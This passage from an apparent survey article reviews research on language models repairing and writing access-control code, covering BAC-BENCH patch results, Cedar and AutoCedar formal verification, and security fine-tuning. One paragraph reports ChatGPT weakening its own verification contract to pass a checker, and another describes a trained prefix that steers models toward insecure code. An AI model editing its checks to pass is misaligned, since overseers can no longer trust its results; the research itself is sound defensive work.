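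Selecting the relevant code made a difference of only six flaws. That doesn't show that context is unimportant, because the version without this step still had the raw source code in its prompt, and most of the contracts were short. But the largest gain came from general knowledge about how contracts assign roles, which fine-tuning might also have supplied. Zhang and colleagues did not test fine-tuning. They decided against it because it risked overfitting, they had no large training set, and they can add a role to a list without retraining.

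ACFix also worked well with a small open model. Llama 3.2, which has 11 billion parameters, repaired 95 of the 118 flaws when it replaced GPT-4 in the tool, compared with 62 for GPT-4 alone. However, Llama 3.2 is newer and may have seen some of the flaws in its training data. Mistral-7B repaired only 58 with ACFix, so the tool does not make every model perform well.

These repair rates are less certain than they look because the researchers had the original developers' fixes for only 20 flaws and attack scripts for 28, so they judged most cases by their own inspection. Smart contracts are also unusually uniform. Most check authorization in a few standard ways, such as comparing the caller's address with the owner's, whereas every web application has its own arrangement.

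### Forty-six flaws in web applications

Liu and colleagues provide the main test of the context argument in ordinary web applications. Their benchmark, BAC-BENCH, contains 46 real access-control flaws from six open-source applications written in PHP, Go, Java and Python. The applications include the medical-records system OpenEMR, the file-storage system Nextcloud and the wiki platform XWiki. The flaws are unevenly distributed, with 20 from the note-taking application Usememos and only two from Nextcloud.

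For each flaw, a model receives a description of the vulnerability and a written account of how to exploit it, and must return a patch. The researchers apply the patch to a running copy of the application, replay the attack, and check that a legitimate user can still perform the same operation. A patch counts as effective only if it applies, compiles where necessary, stops the attack and passes the functional tests.

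In the first test, eight models saw only the source files that the official patch for each flaw had changed, and had to write the whole patch in one reply. Two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, worked on the same flaws with access to the whole repository and no limit on the number of steps. No system had internet access, and each attempted every flaw three times.

On average, the single-turn models repaired 37.68% of the flaws and the agents repaired 77.90%. To find out why, the researchers built two scaffolds, small programs that sit between a model and the code. One reports formatting errors in the patch, and the other lets the model request files. With both scaffolds, the same eight models repaired an average of 66.03% of the flaws.

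| Model | Single turn (%) | With error reports (%) | With error reports and file access (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.43 | 56.52 | 75.36 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.87 | 58.70 | 73.19 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 38.41 | 55.07 | 71.01 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.43 | 40.58 | 64.49 |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.30 | 40.58 | 63.77 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 36.23 | 55.80 | 62.32 |
| MiMo-V2.5 Pro | 26.09 | 39.86 | 60.14 |
| Kimi K2.7-Code | 37.68 | 62.32 | 57.97 |
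| Average | 37.68 | 51.18 | 66.03 |

Claude Opus 4.8 went from joint second-worst to best without any change to its weights. It gained about 26 points with the error reports and another 19 with access to the repository.

### Good repairs in broken patches

A patch file lists the lines to remove and add, with some unchanged lines around them. A header gives the location of each change and the number of lines it covers before and after the edit. The standard tool, `git apply`, rejects the patch if the counts are wrong or the surrounding lines don't match the file exactly.

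The models often got the patch format wrong. In one patch for OpenEMR, Qwen3.7-Max added a plausible permission check and limited a database query to the right patient's records. But the patch's header listed 8 old lines and 13 new ones when the patch contained 9 and 16, so the patch tool rejected it. A patch from Kimi K2.7-Code failed because of one extra blank line.

Only 62.50% of the single-turn patches could be applied. For Claude Opus 4.8 the figure was 42.03%, or 58 of its 138 attempts, and 42 of those 58 patches passed every test. GPT-5.5 got 120 patches to apply, and 84 of them passed. So about 72% of Opus's usable patches worked, compared with 70% of GPT-5.5's. The 30-point gap between the two models in the single-turn test therefore says little about how well they understand authorization. (The patches that applied may have been for easier flaws, so these percentages would probably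 fall if every patch applied.)

The first scaffold, Apply-Feedback, deals with this problem:

1. The model writes a patch from the description of the flaw, the account of the attack and the source files.
2. A program asks `git apply` whether the patch fits the repository, without changing any files yet.
3. If it doesn't fit, the program adds the error message to the conversation and asks the model to revise the patch. The model can have up to five revisions.
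4. The program returns the first patch that fits, or the last attempt if none does.

With this help, 96.11% of patches applied. The average repair rate rose much less, from 37.68% to 51.18%, because many of the newly usable patches were wrong. In the clearest case, GLM-5.2, the share of patches that applied rose from 64% to 98%, but the share that stopped the attack stayed at 43.48%. GPT-5.5's repair rate fell slightly, well within the usual difference between runs.

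The gain from this scaffold is real, but it is weak evidence for the value of repository context. Writing a patch file from memory, with exact line counts, is an unusual task for a model, and a coding agent that edits files directly never has to do it. The fairer baseline for judging the value of repository access is therefore 51.18%.

### The field that did not exist

Kimi K2.7-Code's patch for XWiki shows what a model can miss when it sees only part of a program. The flaw allowed the application to reactivate a disabled account when it should have refused. Kimi's patch added a check of this form before the step that turns the account back on:

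```java
userObject.getIntValue("disabled", 0) == 1   // is this account disabled?
```

This reads the account's `disabled` field, defaulting to 0 if the field doesn't exist. The idea is sensible, but XWiki accounts have no `disabled` field. They have an `active` field, and an account is disabled when `active` is 0. The patch therefore always gets 0, compares it with 1 and treats the account as enabled. Every disabled account passes the check, and the attack still works.

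The real field's name is in `XWikiUser.java`. The official patch did not change that file, so Kimi never received it and had to guess the name. Kimi would have learned the name from reading that file, but not from more training in authorization, unless the training had included XWiki itself.

The second scaffold, Navigate-and-Locate, lets a model do that:

1. The model receives the two descriptions and a listing of the repository's folders and files, but no source code.
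2. It asks for the files it wants to read, and a program adds their contents to the conversation.
3. This continues for up to ten rounds, until the model writes a patch or indicates that it has seen enough.
4. If there is still no patch, the program asks for one based on the files the model has read.

When the researchers combined this with Apply-Feedback, the average repair rate rose from 51.18% to 66.03%. Almost all of the improvement was in security. The share of attempts that stopped the attack rose from 56.88% to 72.37%, while the share that passed the functional tests rose only slightly, from 77.45% to 78.35%.

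In the earlier conditions, the supplied files roughly indicated where the repair belonged. With Navigate-and-Locate, the models had to find the place themselves, which makes the improvement more impressive. Seven of the eight did better, while Kimi dropped by about four points.

The scaffold also gave the models more turns, and the study has no condition with extra turns but no extra files, so some of the improvement may come from the extra turns. Cases like the XWiki patch suggest that the files matter too, since more turns alone would not reveal the name of a field in a file the model hasn't seen.

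Claude Code, which uses Claude Opus 4.8, repaired 78.99% of the flaws, only 3.63 points more than the same model with the two scaffolds. Its three runs ranged from 71.74% to 84.78%, so the difference could easily be chance. Most of the agent's benefit on this task seems to come from reading files and correcting malformed patches.

### Four ways a patch fails

Liu and colleagues also examined why patches failed. Across all the systems and conditions, 2,735 patches applied and compiled, and 810 of these failed at least one behavioural test. The researchers sorted the causes into four kinds:

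- **Position:** the check is in the wrong place. For Usememos, DeepSeek-V4 Pro wrote a reasonable function to verify that a user owns a note, but the code that handles the request never calls that function.
- **Coverage:** the patch leaves out some of the affected operations. It may protect the page that edits a record but not the one that deletes it.
- **Mechanism:** the patch aims at the right rule but carries it out unreliably, for example by calling a library function incorrectly.
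- **Content:** the rule itself is wrong or incomplete. It might admit a record's owner but forget that administrators need access too.

| Kind of failure | Share of all 2,735 patches (%) | Share of the 810 failed patches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 23.44 | 79 |
| Mechanism | 18.21 | 61 |
| Coverage | 10.60 | 36 |
| Position | 6.00 | 20 |

The shares add up to more than the total because a patch can fail in several ways. A language model assigned the labels, and three doctoral students independently relabelled a sample of 108 patches. The model's labels matched the students' majority view 96.3% of the time overall and 92.6% on content, which requires the most judgement.

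The models thus had the least trouble finding the right place and the most trouble working out the right rule. Access to the repository reduced some kinds of failure more than others. Adding Navigate-and-Locate to Apply-Feedback cut coverage failures by about two thirds, from 16.59% of patches to 5.64%, and mechanism failures by more than half, from 27.16% to 11.49%. Content failures fell less, from 31.57% to 18.30%, and remained the most common kind.

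A model with access to the repository can look up which other operations touch the same data and how the project normally checks permissions, but it can learn less from the code about what the owners want.

The failed patches were much more often too permissive than too strict, the opposite of GPT-4's pattern with smart contracts. Of the 810 failures, 588 left the attack open while passing the functional tests, 169 stopped the attack but broke legitimate use, and 53 both left the attack open and broke legitimate use. The tests may explain part of this imbalance, because a patch that changes nothing passes every functional test, and those tests cover only some of the ways a patch can be too strict. The true number of over-restrictive patches is probably higher.

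In the failures that only broke legitimate use, the models had usually put the authorization check in the right place but made it too strict. Fewer than one in ten of these failures had a position or coverage problem, while 72% had the wrong rule.

### Official patches make mistakes too

The applications' official patches, written by human developers, provide a baseline for the repair rates of 66% and 79%. The researchers ran these patches through the same tests, and five of the 46 failed. Two locked out legitimate users, two left the attack open, and one did both. The other 41, or 89%, passed, compared with 78.99% for the best agent.

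One of the five was a repair to OpenEMR's patient portal. A patient could open someone else's appointment by changing its number in the request. In August 2022, the developers added a check that retrieves the patient's own appointments and looks for the requested number among them. In simplified form:

```php
$position = array_search($requested, $own_appointments);
if (!$position) {
    exit("error");
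}
```

The PHP function `array_search` returns the position of the item it finds, or `false` if it finds nothing. PHP counts positions from zero, and it treats zero as `false` in a test like this one.

Suppose a patient has appointments 501, 502 and 503, in that order. A search for 502 returns position 1, so the page opens. A search for a stranger's appointment, 777, returns `false`, so the page correctly stays closed. But a search for 501 returns position 0, which PHP treats as `false`, so the page stays closed for that appointment too. A patient with only one appointment could not open the page at all.

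The rule was right and the check was in the right place. The check stopped the attack, but it also locked some patients out of their own appointments for nearly two years. The developers ended the lockout in August 2024 by changing the condition to refuse only if the result is exactly `false`. A patch by Gemini 3.5 Flash avoided the problem by looking up the appointment's patient in the database and comparing that patient with the one who had logged in.

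A second OpenEMR repair, from March 2023, had a similar fault. It checked for a permission called `prescriptions`, but the system stores that permission as `rx`. The lookup found nothing, so the application refused everyone, including doctors. A user reported in May that physicians could no longer fill in prescriptions, and the developers corrected the name the next day. Several of the models' patches used `rx` from the start.

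These cases don't show that the models were more careful than the developers. OpenEMR published both corrections well before the models came out in 2026, so the corrections may have been in the training data. Liu and colleagues found almost no exact copies of official fixes among the patches they sampled, but a model could have learned that the right name is `rx` without copying the patch.

Memorization cannot explain another result. In Apache InLong, a data-integration system, users could delete other people's data sources by changing an identifier. The official patch from 2023 protected the operations that delete, stop and restart a source. Many of the models' patches also protected `forceDelete`, a related operation that removes all the sources in a particular data stream at once, although nobody had asked the models to do this. The researchers then found that `forceDelete` had been open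 to the same attack for more than three years. The maintainers fixed it on 22 June 2026, after every model in the study had been released.

### Help that a developer would not have

In all these results, the models started with a report that a flaw existed and an account of how to exploit it, which gave them part of the answer. In the OpenEMR case, this effectively told them the policy that a patient must not be able to open another patient's appointment by changing the appointment number. A developer who asks a model for a new appointments page may never mention that policy, so the model would have to notice on its own that the page needs an ownership check. BAC-BENCH does not measure whether it would.

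Repairing a known flaw is probably the easier task, but even when the flaw was described and the whole repository was available, the most common failure was getting the rule wrong. Repository access can supply the name of a field or an example from a neighbouring page, but neither will help a model that hasn't detected the missing check. If the neighbouring page has the same flaw, the example will mislead the model.

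The feedback in the study was also very limited. Apply-Feedback reported whether a patch fitted the files, but not whether it stopped the attack. A developer with a working exploit could run it after every attempt and return the result to the model, which would expose the 588 patches that passed the functional tests but left the attack open. The developer would also need to return the functional test results, to catch patches that block legitimate requests.

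BAC-BENCH did not fine-tune any model, so it also cannot show whether context matters more than training. Its results do not contradict the gains from training in RAISE, because the tasks differ. The prompt in RAISE already contained the requirement and the schema, so there was no application to explore, whereas much of the difficulty in BAC-BENCH comes from the particular application.

The two approaches may also work best together. Even after training, the small model in RAISE improved a great deal when it was given the solver's counterexamples. A direct test would take one model, fine-tune a copy on authorization repairs, and run both versions with and without access to the repository. The test should use applications absent from the training data, because a model trained on XWiki might produce the name of the `active` field without opening the file.

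## The case for proving every output against a formal target

The best trained model that Zhou and colleagues tested still got more than half of its policies wrong at the first attempt, and the best coding agent in Liu and colleagues' benchmark left about a fifth of the flaws unrepaired. A third group of researchers would accept such error rates and use a separate program to check every candidate before release. The program rejects any candidate that violates a formal statement of what it must allow and deny. A model that succeeds one time in three then needs about three attempts, and its failures cause delays instead of security holes.

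The argument holds only if the checker never passes a wrong policy and the formal statement itself is right. For Cedar policies, the first condition is nearly met, but the second is much harder to meet.

### Contracts for a bank

In an early attempt in 2024, *Pairing Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Rubio-Medrano, Kotak and colleagues had ChatGPT, Google Bard and Microsoft Copilot write Java code for a bank with teller, supervisor and manager roles. Those models are long out of date, so their performance is only of historical interest, but the problems that came up around the checker still matter.

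The researchers stated the bank's rules as contracts on methods, the named operations of a Java program. A precondition must hold when another part of the program calls the method. In return, the method must make its postcondition true by the time it finishes. In simplified form, the contract for a withdrawal was:

```java
//@ requires amount > 0 && amount <= balance;
//@ requires !isFrozen;
//@ requires role == SUPERVISOR || role == MANAGER;
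//@ ensures  balance == \old(balance) - amount;
void withdraw(double amount)
```

The `requires` lines are preconditions and the `ensures` line is a postcondition, in which `\old(balance)` means the balance before the call. The work went through six steps:

1. A developer listed the basic operations and rules, and the models suggested more, such as freezing an account.
2. The models drafted contracts.
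3. The developers corrected and completed the contracts by hand.
4. They turned the clauses of each contract into prompts.
5. The models wrote code from the prompts.
6. OpenJML, a checker for Java contracts, examined the code, and the researchers passed its error messages back to the model.

OpenJML can check contracts while a program runs, or it can try to prove them without running the program. The second mode caught a mistake in a withdrawal method that ChatGPT had written for managers. The method called the ordinary withdrawal method without first checking that the account wasn't frozen. The ordinary method made that check itself, so no money could have left a frozen account, but the code still broke the contract.

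When the researchers reported the error, ChatGPT first changed the contract. It added the missing check only after they told it to correct the code. A model that can edit its own target can always pass by weakening it, so the target has to stay fixed while the model works.

The checker could not detect rules missing from the contracts. None of the three models' first-draft contracts for `withdraw` mentioned roles, so code that let a teller withdraw money would have satisfied them. The developers added the role rule in step 3, and the refinement took moderate to considerable effort. But the rule was a precondition, which the caller must meet. OpenJML assumes that whoever calls `withdraw` is a supervisor or manager, and ChatGPT's version of the method contains no role check. That is safe only if something also verifies every caller, including code that receives outside requests.

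In a second exercise, the models wrote a small library for managing roles and then drafted contracts from the finished code. For the method that reports whether a user has a permission, Bard's contract required only that the result be true or false, which even an incorrect version of the method would satisfy. ChatGPT's contract was close to correct, but OpenJML could not prove a slightly adjusted version. Java programs can be too complicated for an automatic prover, which may then raise false alarms or miss faults.

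### Comparing every request at once

Cedar's designers avoided this difficulty by restricting the language. A Cedar policy has no general loops and changes no data. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues explain in *Cedar* (2024) that these limits make it possible to translate any valid policy into a logical formula that is true of exactly the requests the policy allows. An SMT solver then either finds values that make a formula true or proves that no such values exist.

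The payment rule from the first section shows how a comparison works. For a finance manager, let *B* mean that it is business hours, *N* that the request comes from the corporate network, and *A* that the invoice is approved. The correct rule and the faulty version with a separate permit become:

- correct: *B* ∧ (*N* ∨ *A*)
- separate permit: (*B* ∧ *A*) ∨ *N*

To find out whether the faulty version allows too much, the solver looks for values that satisfy the second formula and violate the first:

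((*B* ∧ *A*) ∨ *N*) ∧ ¬(*B* ∧ (*N* ∨ *A*))

Setting *B* to false and *N* to true satisfies the formula, so the counterexample is a payment from the office network at night. The solver then checks the opposite direction, (*B* ∧ (*N* ∨ *A*)) ∧ ¬((*B* ∧ *A*) ∨ *N*). The second half requires *N* to be false and at least one of *B* and *A* to be false. But when *N* is false, the first half requires both *B* and *A* to be true. No values can satisfy both halves, so the solver has proved that the faulty version never denies a payment the correct rule allows.

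Real policies also refer to users, records and groups, and an application may have any number of them. The translation therefore uses symbols for an unknown user and an unknown record, and unknown functions for their attributes and groups, so one query covers an application of any size.

Cedar lets groups contain other groups but forbids cycles. Without that rule, a solver could return a counterexample in which team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A. A formula forbidding cycles among all possible groups can leave the solver without an answer, so Cedar's translation forbids them only among the users, records and groups that the policy's expressions refer to. Cutler and colleagues show that this is enough. The solver can therefore always reach an answer in principle, any difference it reports is real, and a report of no difference is proof that there is none.

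Formal checking is also fast. In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) ran a demonstration tool on eight example applications. Each query took under 20 milliseconds to generate and under 40 milliseconds to solve. The tool found possible authoring mistakes in three of the eight applications.

Ordinary tests compare policies only on the requests somebody thought to test. *Introducing Cedar Analysis* (2025), from Cedar's creator, AWS, gives an example where this matters. A photo-sharing application has one policy that lets people view their own photos and any public PNG or JPEG file. A developer splits it into three simpler rules: owners may view their photos, anyone may view image files, and nobody may view private files.

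The new version passes the obvious tests. Owners and strangers can open public photos, and strangers cannot open private ones. But the "forbid" rule overrides the owners' permit, so owners can no longer open their own private photos. The solver reports that the new policy is less permissive than the old one. Moving the privacy condition into the image-file rule fixes the problem, and the solver then proves the two versions equivalent.

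In this example, the old policy served as the target. Somebody writing a policy for a new application has only a description in English.

### From six sentences to a target

Vatsa and colleagues built AutoCedar to turn such a description into a target before any model writes the policy. Their running example is a web application where a musician shares a new album. Band members and the producer may download tracks, nobody may download a track under embargo, and fans may stream a track after its release. The application must deny everything else.

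A language model proposes the target in small pieces, and a person or another model approves or rejects each one. In this run, Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, made the proposals and another model reviewed them.

The first pieces are schema atoms. Each declares one item of vocabulary, such as a record type, an attribute or an action. Here the model proposed linking each track to its album, each album to its band, and each band to a list of its members.

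The intent map then records what each sentence governs. On its own, the sentence about the producer could create a second way to qualify for downloads, or it could mean that only a band member who is also the producer may download. The word "also" suggests the first reading, and the map makes that choice explicit. In general, the map allows a request that meets every restriction on the action and all the conditions of at least one way to qualify.

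For each sentence, the model then writes a condition atom, which is a single Cedar condition that expresses only that sentence. In Cedar, `principal` is the user making the request and `resource` is the thing requested.

| Sentence, in short | Place in the intent map | Condition atom |
|---|---|---|
| Band members may download | one way to download | `resource.album.band.members.contains(principal)` |
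| The producer may download | another way to download | `principal.isProducer` |
| No downloads under embargo | restriction on all downloads | `!resource.underEmbargo` |
| Fans may stream after release | the only way to stream | `principal.isFan && resource.isReleased` |

Cedar's tools check every atom before the reviewer sees it. They reject atoms that cannot be right, such as those that don't fit the schema or that allow every request or none. The reviewer then judges whether the remaining atoms match their sentences.

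AutoCedar calculates the floors and ceilings from the approved atoms without using a model. Let *M* mean that the user is a member of the album's band, *P* that the user is a producer, and *E* that the track is under embargo. The two floors for downloading are *M* ∧ ¬*E* and *P* ∧ ¬*E*, and the policy must allow every request that satisfies either. The ceiling joins them:

(*M* ∧ ¬*E*) ∨ (*P* ∧ ¬*E*)

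The description rules out everything it doesn't mention, so the policy may allow no other downloads, and the target fixes the policy's behaviour exactly. If the description had left the list of downloaders open, the ceiling would be just ¬*E*, and a policy that also let the record label's staff download tracks would pass.

Streaming adds one floor and one ceiling. Two more checks, one for each action, confirm that the policy never causes an error while running, which brings the example's total to seven. These two matter because Cedar ignores a rule that fails with an error. If the embargo rule read a field that some tracks lacked, Cedar would skip the ban for those tracks and could allow the download.

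### Repair with a fixed target

The model now writes the whole policy from the schema and a plain-English summary of the target. If a check fails, AutoCedar sends back the name of the check, an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy and, where possible, a counterexample. The model can revise only its policy. If 20 attempts fail (the default limit), AutoCedar returns no policy.

In the album example, the first policy passed all seven checks. To show a failure, the researchers deleted its embargo rule by hand. The solver returned a case in which a producer outside the band could download an embargoed track, and AutoCedar prompted the model to tighten the policy's conditions. A failure occurred without manual editing when the model wrote a policy from the requirements for CyberChair, a conference-management system. The first policy denied reviewers access to reviews they had submitted,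 and the second passed all 79 checks.

When AutoCedar has calculated the target, the last step, writing the policy, doesn't strictly need a model. The floors are valid Cedar rules, and joining them gives a policy that passes every check. A model may write a shorter, more readable policy, for example by using a single embargo rule instead of repeating the same condition in two permits, but most of the difficulty is in building the target. The search for a policy matters more when the target comes from elsewhere, because that target may include liveness checks, which the floors alone might not satisfy.

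CedarBench tests that search. Each of its 221 tasks supplies a schema, a description and a finished verification plan. Seventy-nine tasks are variations on the official Cedar examples, and Vatsa and colleagues wrote the other 142 by hand to cover cases such as delegation, revoked access and emergency overrides. With AutoCedar, both GPT-5.5 at low effort and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved all 221. GPT-5.5 needed 1.67 attempts per task on average and cost about four cents per task, while Haiku needed 2.51 attempts and cost about two cents.

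Haiku's result is good evidence that a weak model can suffice. Given only the description, with no schema or feedback, it had failed to produce a valid schema and policy for any task, even in three tries. Part of the improvement comes from being given the schema, which it no longer had to write.

A test on 100 of the tasks compared different kinds of feedback. In one attempt per task, GPT-5.5 solved the 85 mentioned earlier without the plan and 84 with it. Feedback from the solver's raw output raised this to 94, and AutoCedar's messages raised it to 100. The plan did cut the average number of violations per task from 15.58 to 0.27, but a checker must still reject policies that are only nearly correct.

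### Correct against an independent answer

A perfect score on CedarBench shows that the policies satisfied their plans. The 200 cases mentioned earlier test whether AutoCedar builds the right plan. For each case, a program compiled structured rules into the correct policy, called the gold policy, and a model rewrote the same rules as an English requirement. AutoCedar and direct generation both received the requirement and the schema, and both used GPT-6-Luna.

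AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the gold policy in 178 cases (89%), compared with 132 (66%) for direct generation. Three of AutoCedar's runs never finished, and in the other 19 failures the policy satisfied a faulty plan, so nearly one in ten of the policies it certified was wrong. Direct generation was wrong in about one case in three, but it gave no certificate that might lead somebody to trust the result.

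A harder test started from real requirements documents for course registration, conference management and a medical-records system called iTrust, and both methods had to write the schema as well as the policy. The researchers derived 316 requests, with the correct decision for each, from another group's annotations of the documents. AutoCedar's schemas could express 270 of these requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly.

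The schema could not faithfully express the other 46 requests. It may have lacked a matching action or a field for a fact on which the decision depended. The application cannot submit such a request to the policy, so the policy doesn't decide it wrongly. Developers would have to extend the schema or use the nearest available form, which might give the wrong answer. Some of the 46 may not reflect gaps in the schema, since the annotated sentences include workflow descriptions that aren't access rules. If all 46 count as failures, AutoCedar handled 84.8% of the requests.

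A schema's coverage means little unless the decisions made in it are accurate. Direct generation could express 253 requests but decided only 109 of them correctly. On iTrust, it could express slightly more requests than AutoCedar, 189 against 181, because its schema used broad actions and generic records. But that schema lacked distinctions on which the decisions depended, so direct generation decided only 51 of the 189 correctly.

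### Why direct generation scores so differently

The 66% for direct generation looks inconsistent with RAISE, where general models got about a third of their policies right. Other studies have reported figures from 36% to nearly 100%. Most of the spread comes from differences in what the models were given and what the researchers counted as success.

Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025), in *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 lists of 35 to 180 requests to allow or deny and asked for a policy in AWS's older policy language, IAM. On average, the policies decided 83.82% of the listed requests correctly. This measure is much more lenient than equivalence, under which a policy that gets 150 of 180 requests right would score zero instead of 83%.

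The same study included 47 policies with known correct versions. When GPT-4 worked from a loose English description, most of its policies were incomparable with the originals, meaning that the generated policy and the original each allowed something the other denied. Its policies were much closer to the originals when the description used a structured notation similar to the policy language, but a person writing that notation has already done much of the work of writing the policy.

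*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) tested whether models could explain an existing policy and then reconstruct it from their own explanation. Reasoning models reproduced the original behaviour in 36.0% to 93.7% of cases. Even the high figure is weak evidence that a model could write a policy from a manager's email, because the model wrote its explanation from a finished policy and could include the exact conditions.

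The highest figures measure whether policies are valid, meaning that they follow the rules of the language and fit the schema. *Reparo* (2026) generates policies from the contents of a code repository and repairs them using a validator's error messages, after which 99% to 100% were valid. The study measures correctness separately, by comparing the policies' decisions with independently generated test answers.

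| Study and model | Model's input | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vatsa, Patel and Eiers, GPT-4 | list of requests | each listed request | 83.82% |
| *Neurosymbolic Characterization*, reasoning models | model's own explanation of a policy | same behaviour as the original | 36.0–93.7% |
| Vatsa and colleagues, GPT-6-Luna | explicit requirement and schema | same behaviour as the gold policy | 66.0% |
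| Vatsa and colleagues, GPT-6-Luna | requirements document, no schema | each request, with inexpressible ones as failures | 34.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra | requirement and schema | every check in a plan | 33.60% |
| *Reparo*, after repair | repository contents and validator errors | valid policy | 99–100% |

GPT-6-Luna's two results show how much the task matters. Its score fell by almost half when it had to write the schema, even though that task was judged on single requests, which is the easier standard.

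The gap between 66.0% and 33.60% is harder to explain, because both tests supplied a schema and judged whole policies strictly. The models and prompts differed. The wording probably matters too, since the gold cases began as structured rules and their English is more explicit than that of most real requirements.

### Checking the checker

A proof about a policy is of little use if the software that applies the policy behaves differently. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the developers guard against this by building the engine twice. One version is a 1,673-line model in Lean, a language for writing programs together with proofs that a computer can check. The version that applications use is written in Rust and is more than nine times as long.

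The developers proved several properties of the Lean model, including that it combines "permit" and "forbid" rules as intended. They also proved that a policy accepted by Cedar's validator never causes a type error, such as comparing a number with a name. While working on the proofs, they found four bugs in the validator, one of which made it run forever on certain inputs.

The developers check the Rust version, which no proof covers, with differential random testing. Every day, a program generates millions of policies, data sets and requests, runs both versions on them and reports any disagreement. By 2024, this and related tests of the Rust code alone had found 21 bugs. In one, the Rust code accepted an internet address format that the model rejected, which could affect a rule about the corporate network.

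The random tests also missed bugs, including an error in the Rust engine's `in` operation, which decides whether a user belongs to a group. The generator never produced an input that revealed the error, which the developers have since fixed. The solver considers every request when it compares policies, but that guarantee doesn't cover the engine that applies them, where confidence rests on a very large sample of test inputs.

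The translation from policies to formulas can also introduce errors. As of 2024, its designers had proved it correct only on paper. Torlak has since used Lean to implement and verify both the translation and the code that turns the solver's answer into a counterexample. The proofs exposed subtle bugs in the translation. Users still have to trust the solver.

In *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints*, Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers (2026) remove the gap between model and engine by generating the enforcement code from its specification. They are responding to a series of flaws in commercial security products whose code failed to enforce correct policies. In the firewall OPNsense, the code checked whether a permitted address appeared anywhere in the requested one, so an attacker could reach a forbidden address by adding `?api/core/menu` to the end of it.

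Their gate copies the relevant facts about each request and up to eight rules into a 75-byte block. It accepts the request if the user is within the rate limit and at least one rule matches on four points: the exact address, the method (such as reading or writing), a minimum role, and any special capabilities. EverParse turns a 245-line specification of this test into C code and proves that the code accepts exactly the blocks that satisfy the specification. Because the rules are part of the data, one proof covers every policy the format can express. In the worst case, a decision takes 17 billionths of a second.

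However, the language is very limited. It has no wildcards, and its rules cannot compare a record's owner with the caller, so it could not express the condition missing from the invoice page. The guarantee also depends on components that are trusted without proof, including the C compiler and a short piece of handwritten code that copies the bytes into place. For ownership rules, a more expressive language with a heavily tested engine is currently the more useful compromise.

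### The band member from another band

The most serious weakness of this approach lies in the target. Vatsa and colleagues point out that the album's schema could have given each user a role, stored as text. The sentence about band members would then have become:

```cedar
principal.role == "band member"
```

This condition lets a member of any band download the album, which is in effect an object-level flaw, even though the condition looks reasonable. AutoCedar would calculate the floor and the ceiling from it, the model would write a matching policy, and the solver would correctly prove that the policy agrees with those bounds. Later checks cannot find the error because they all use the same vocabulary.

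The actual run avoided this mistake for the band but left the same question open for the producer. The approved condition, `principal.isProducer`, describes the user and isn't tied to the album. If the musician meant only this album's producer, the verified policy lets every producer on the site download her tracks. Vatsa and colleagues use this case to show how a correction works. AutoCedar withdraws approval of that one atom, adds a producer field to albums, recalculates the target and checks a new policy, while the other atoms stay approved. This correction depends on somebody noticing the problem, which the model reviewer had failed to catch.

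A reviewer is more likely to notice an error when comparing one sentence with one condition than when reading a finished policy with dozens of rules, but has more decisions to make. The few cents per task on CedarBench cover only the final search, because the benchmark supplies the schema and the plan. For a new application, the model must also propose each schema atom, the intent map and at least one condition for every rule, with reviews along the way. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated the system with human reviewers, so the amount of human time it needs is unknown. The extra work is probably easy to justify for a policy that guards medical records, but it may not be for a small internal tool whose rules change every week.

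### The application that never asks

A proved policy protects only the requests that the application checks against it. An application that uses Cedar replaces the nested conditions in each function with one call to the engine, roughly `if not client.is_authorized(...)`, followed by a refusal. This standard call is easier to write correctly than a new set of conditions each time, but a developer or a model can still leave it out. If the invoice page never makes the call, unauthorized users can read the invoices even if the solver has proved every property of the invoice policy.

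One answer is to put the check where the application cannot avoid it. AWS does this for AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses which tools to use. Its *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* (2026) argues that developers should treat the language model as an untrusted actor. In AgentCore, AWS's platform for agents, a gateway intercepts the agent's traffic and, according to AWS's documentation, evaluates each request against Cedar policies before allowing access to a tool. The model cannot skip this check, whatever it requests. Iammongkol and colleagues get a similar effect by running their gate on seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proved design that keeps components apart and forces every request through the gate.

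A gateway can enforce only rules that it can check using the request and the data it holds. It can block an agent from calling the invoice tool entirely. But if the tool accepts an invoice number and later looks up the owner in its own database, the gateway may not have the data to check whose invoice it is. The ownership check then has to go inside the tool, in ordinary application code that no Cedar proof covers.

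## Whether security fine-tuning produces code that is both safe and working

Researchers have been fine-tuning models to write more secure application code since at least 2023, and they report large gains. But many of them tested security on one set of tasks and whether the code worked on another. With separate tasks, a model can look safer because more of its code is broken.

The joint score is the share of outputs that are both secure and functionally correct, so a model can't raise it by writing safe code that doesn't work. Early fine-tuning recipes had poor joint scores, while some later ones made real gains. Almost all of this evidence concerns flaws such as injection and unsafe file handling. None of the studies below reports whether fine-tuning made a model better at writing ownership or role checks.

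### Steering a model, and learning from fixes

In 2023, Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev introduced SVEN, an early and influential method for training code models to write safer code. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a prefix, a short series of vectors that the model processes before the programmer's text, to shift its predictions towards safer code. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues reran SVEN on its original test in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026), using a model of about two billion parameters. CodeQL, a static analyser that searches source code for known vulnerability patterns without running it, rated 93.7% of the outputs secure.

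He and Vechev trained a second prefix that pushes a model towards insecure code. When the model used this prefix, CodeQL rated only 35.2% of its outputs secure. Training data can therefore make generated code more or less secure, and ordinary tests of coding ability may not reveal the difference. On HumanEval, a benchmark of small programming problems unrelated to security, the model solved 12.5% of problems at the first attempt with the insecure prefix and 11.7% with the secure one.

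SafeCoder (2024) uses LoRA to fine-tune a model on pairs of code samples, one from before and one from after a developer fixed a vulnerability. Training makes the model more likely to produce the fixed version and penalises the vulnerable one. The researchers also mixed in general training data to preserve the model's other abilities. Good pairs are scarce. *Secure-Instruct* (Li, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the SafeCoder team searched 145 million code changes, collected 1,211 candidates and kept 465 after checking them by hand.

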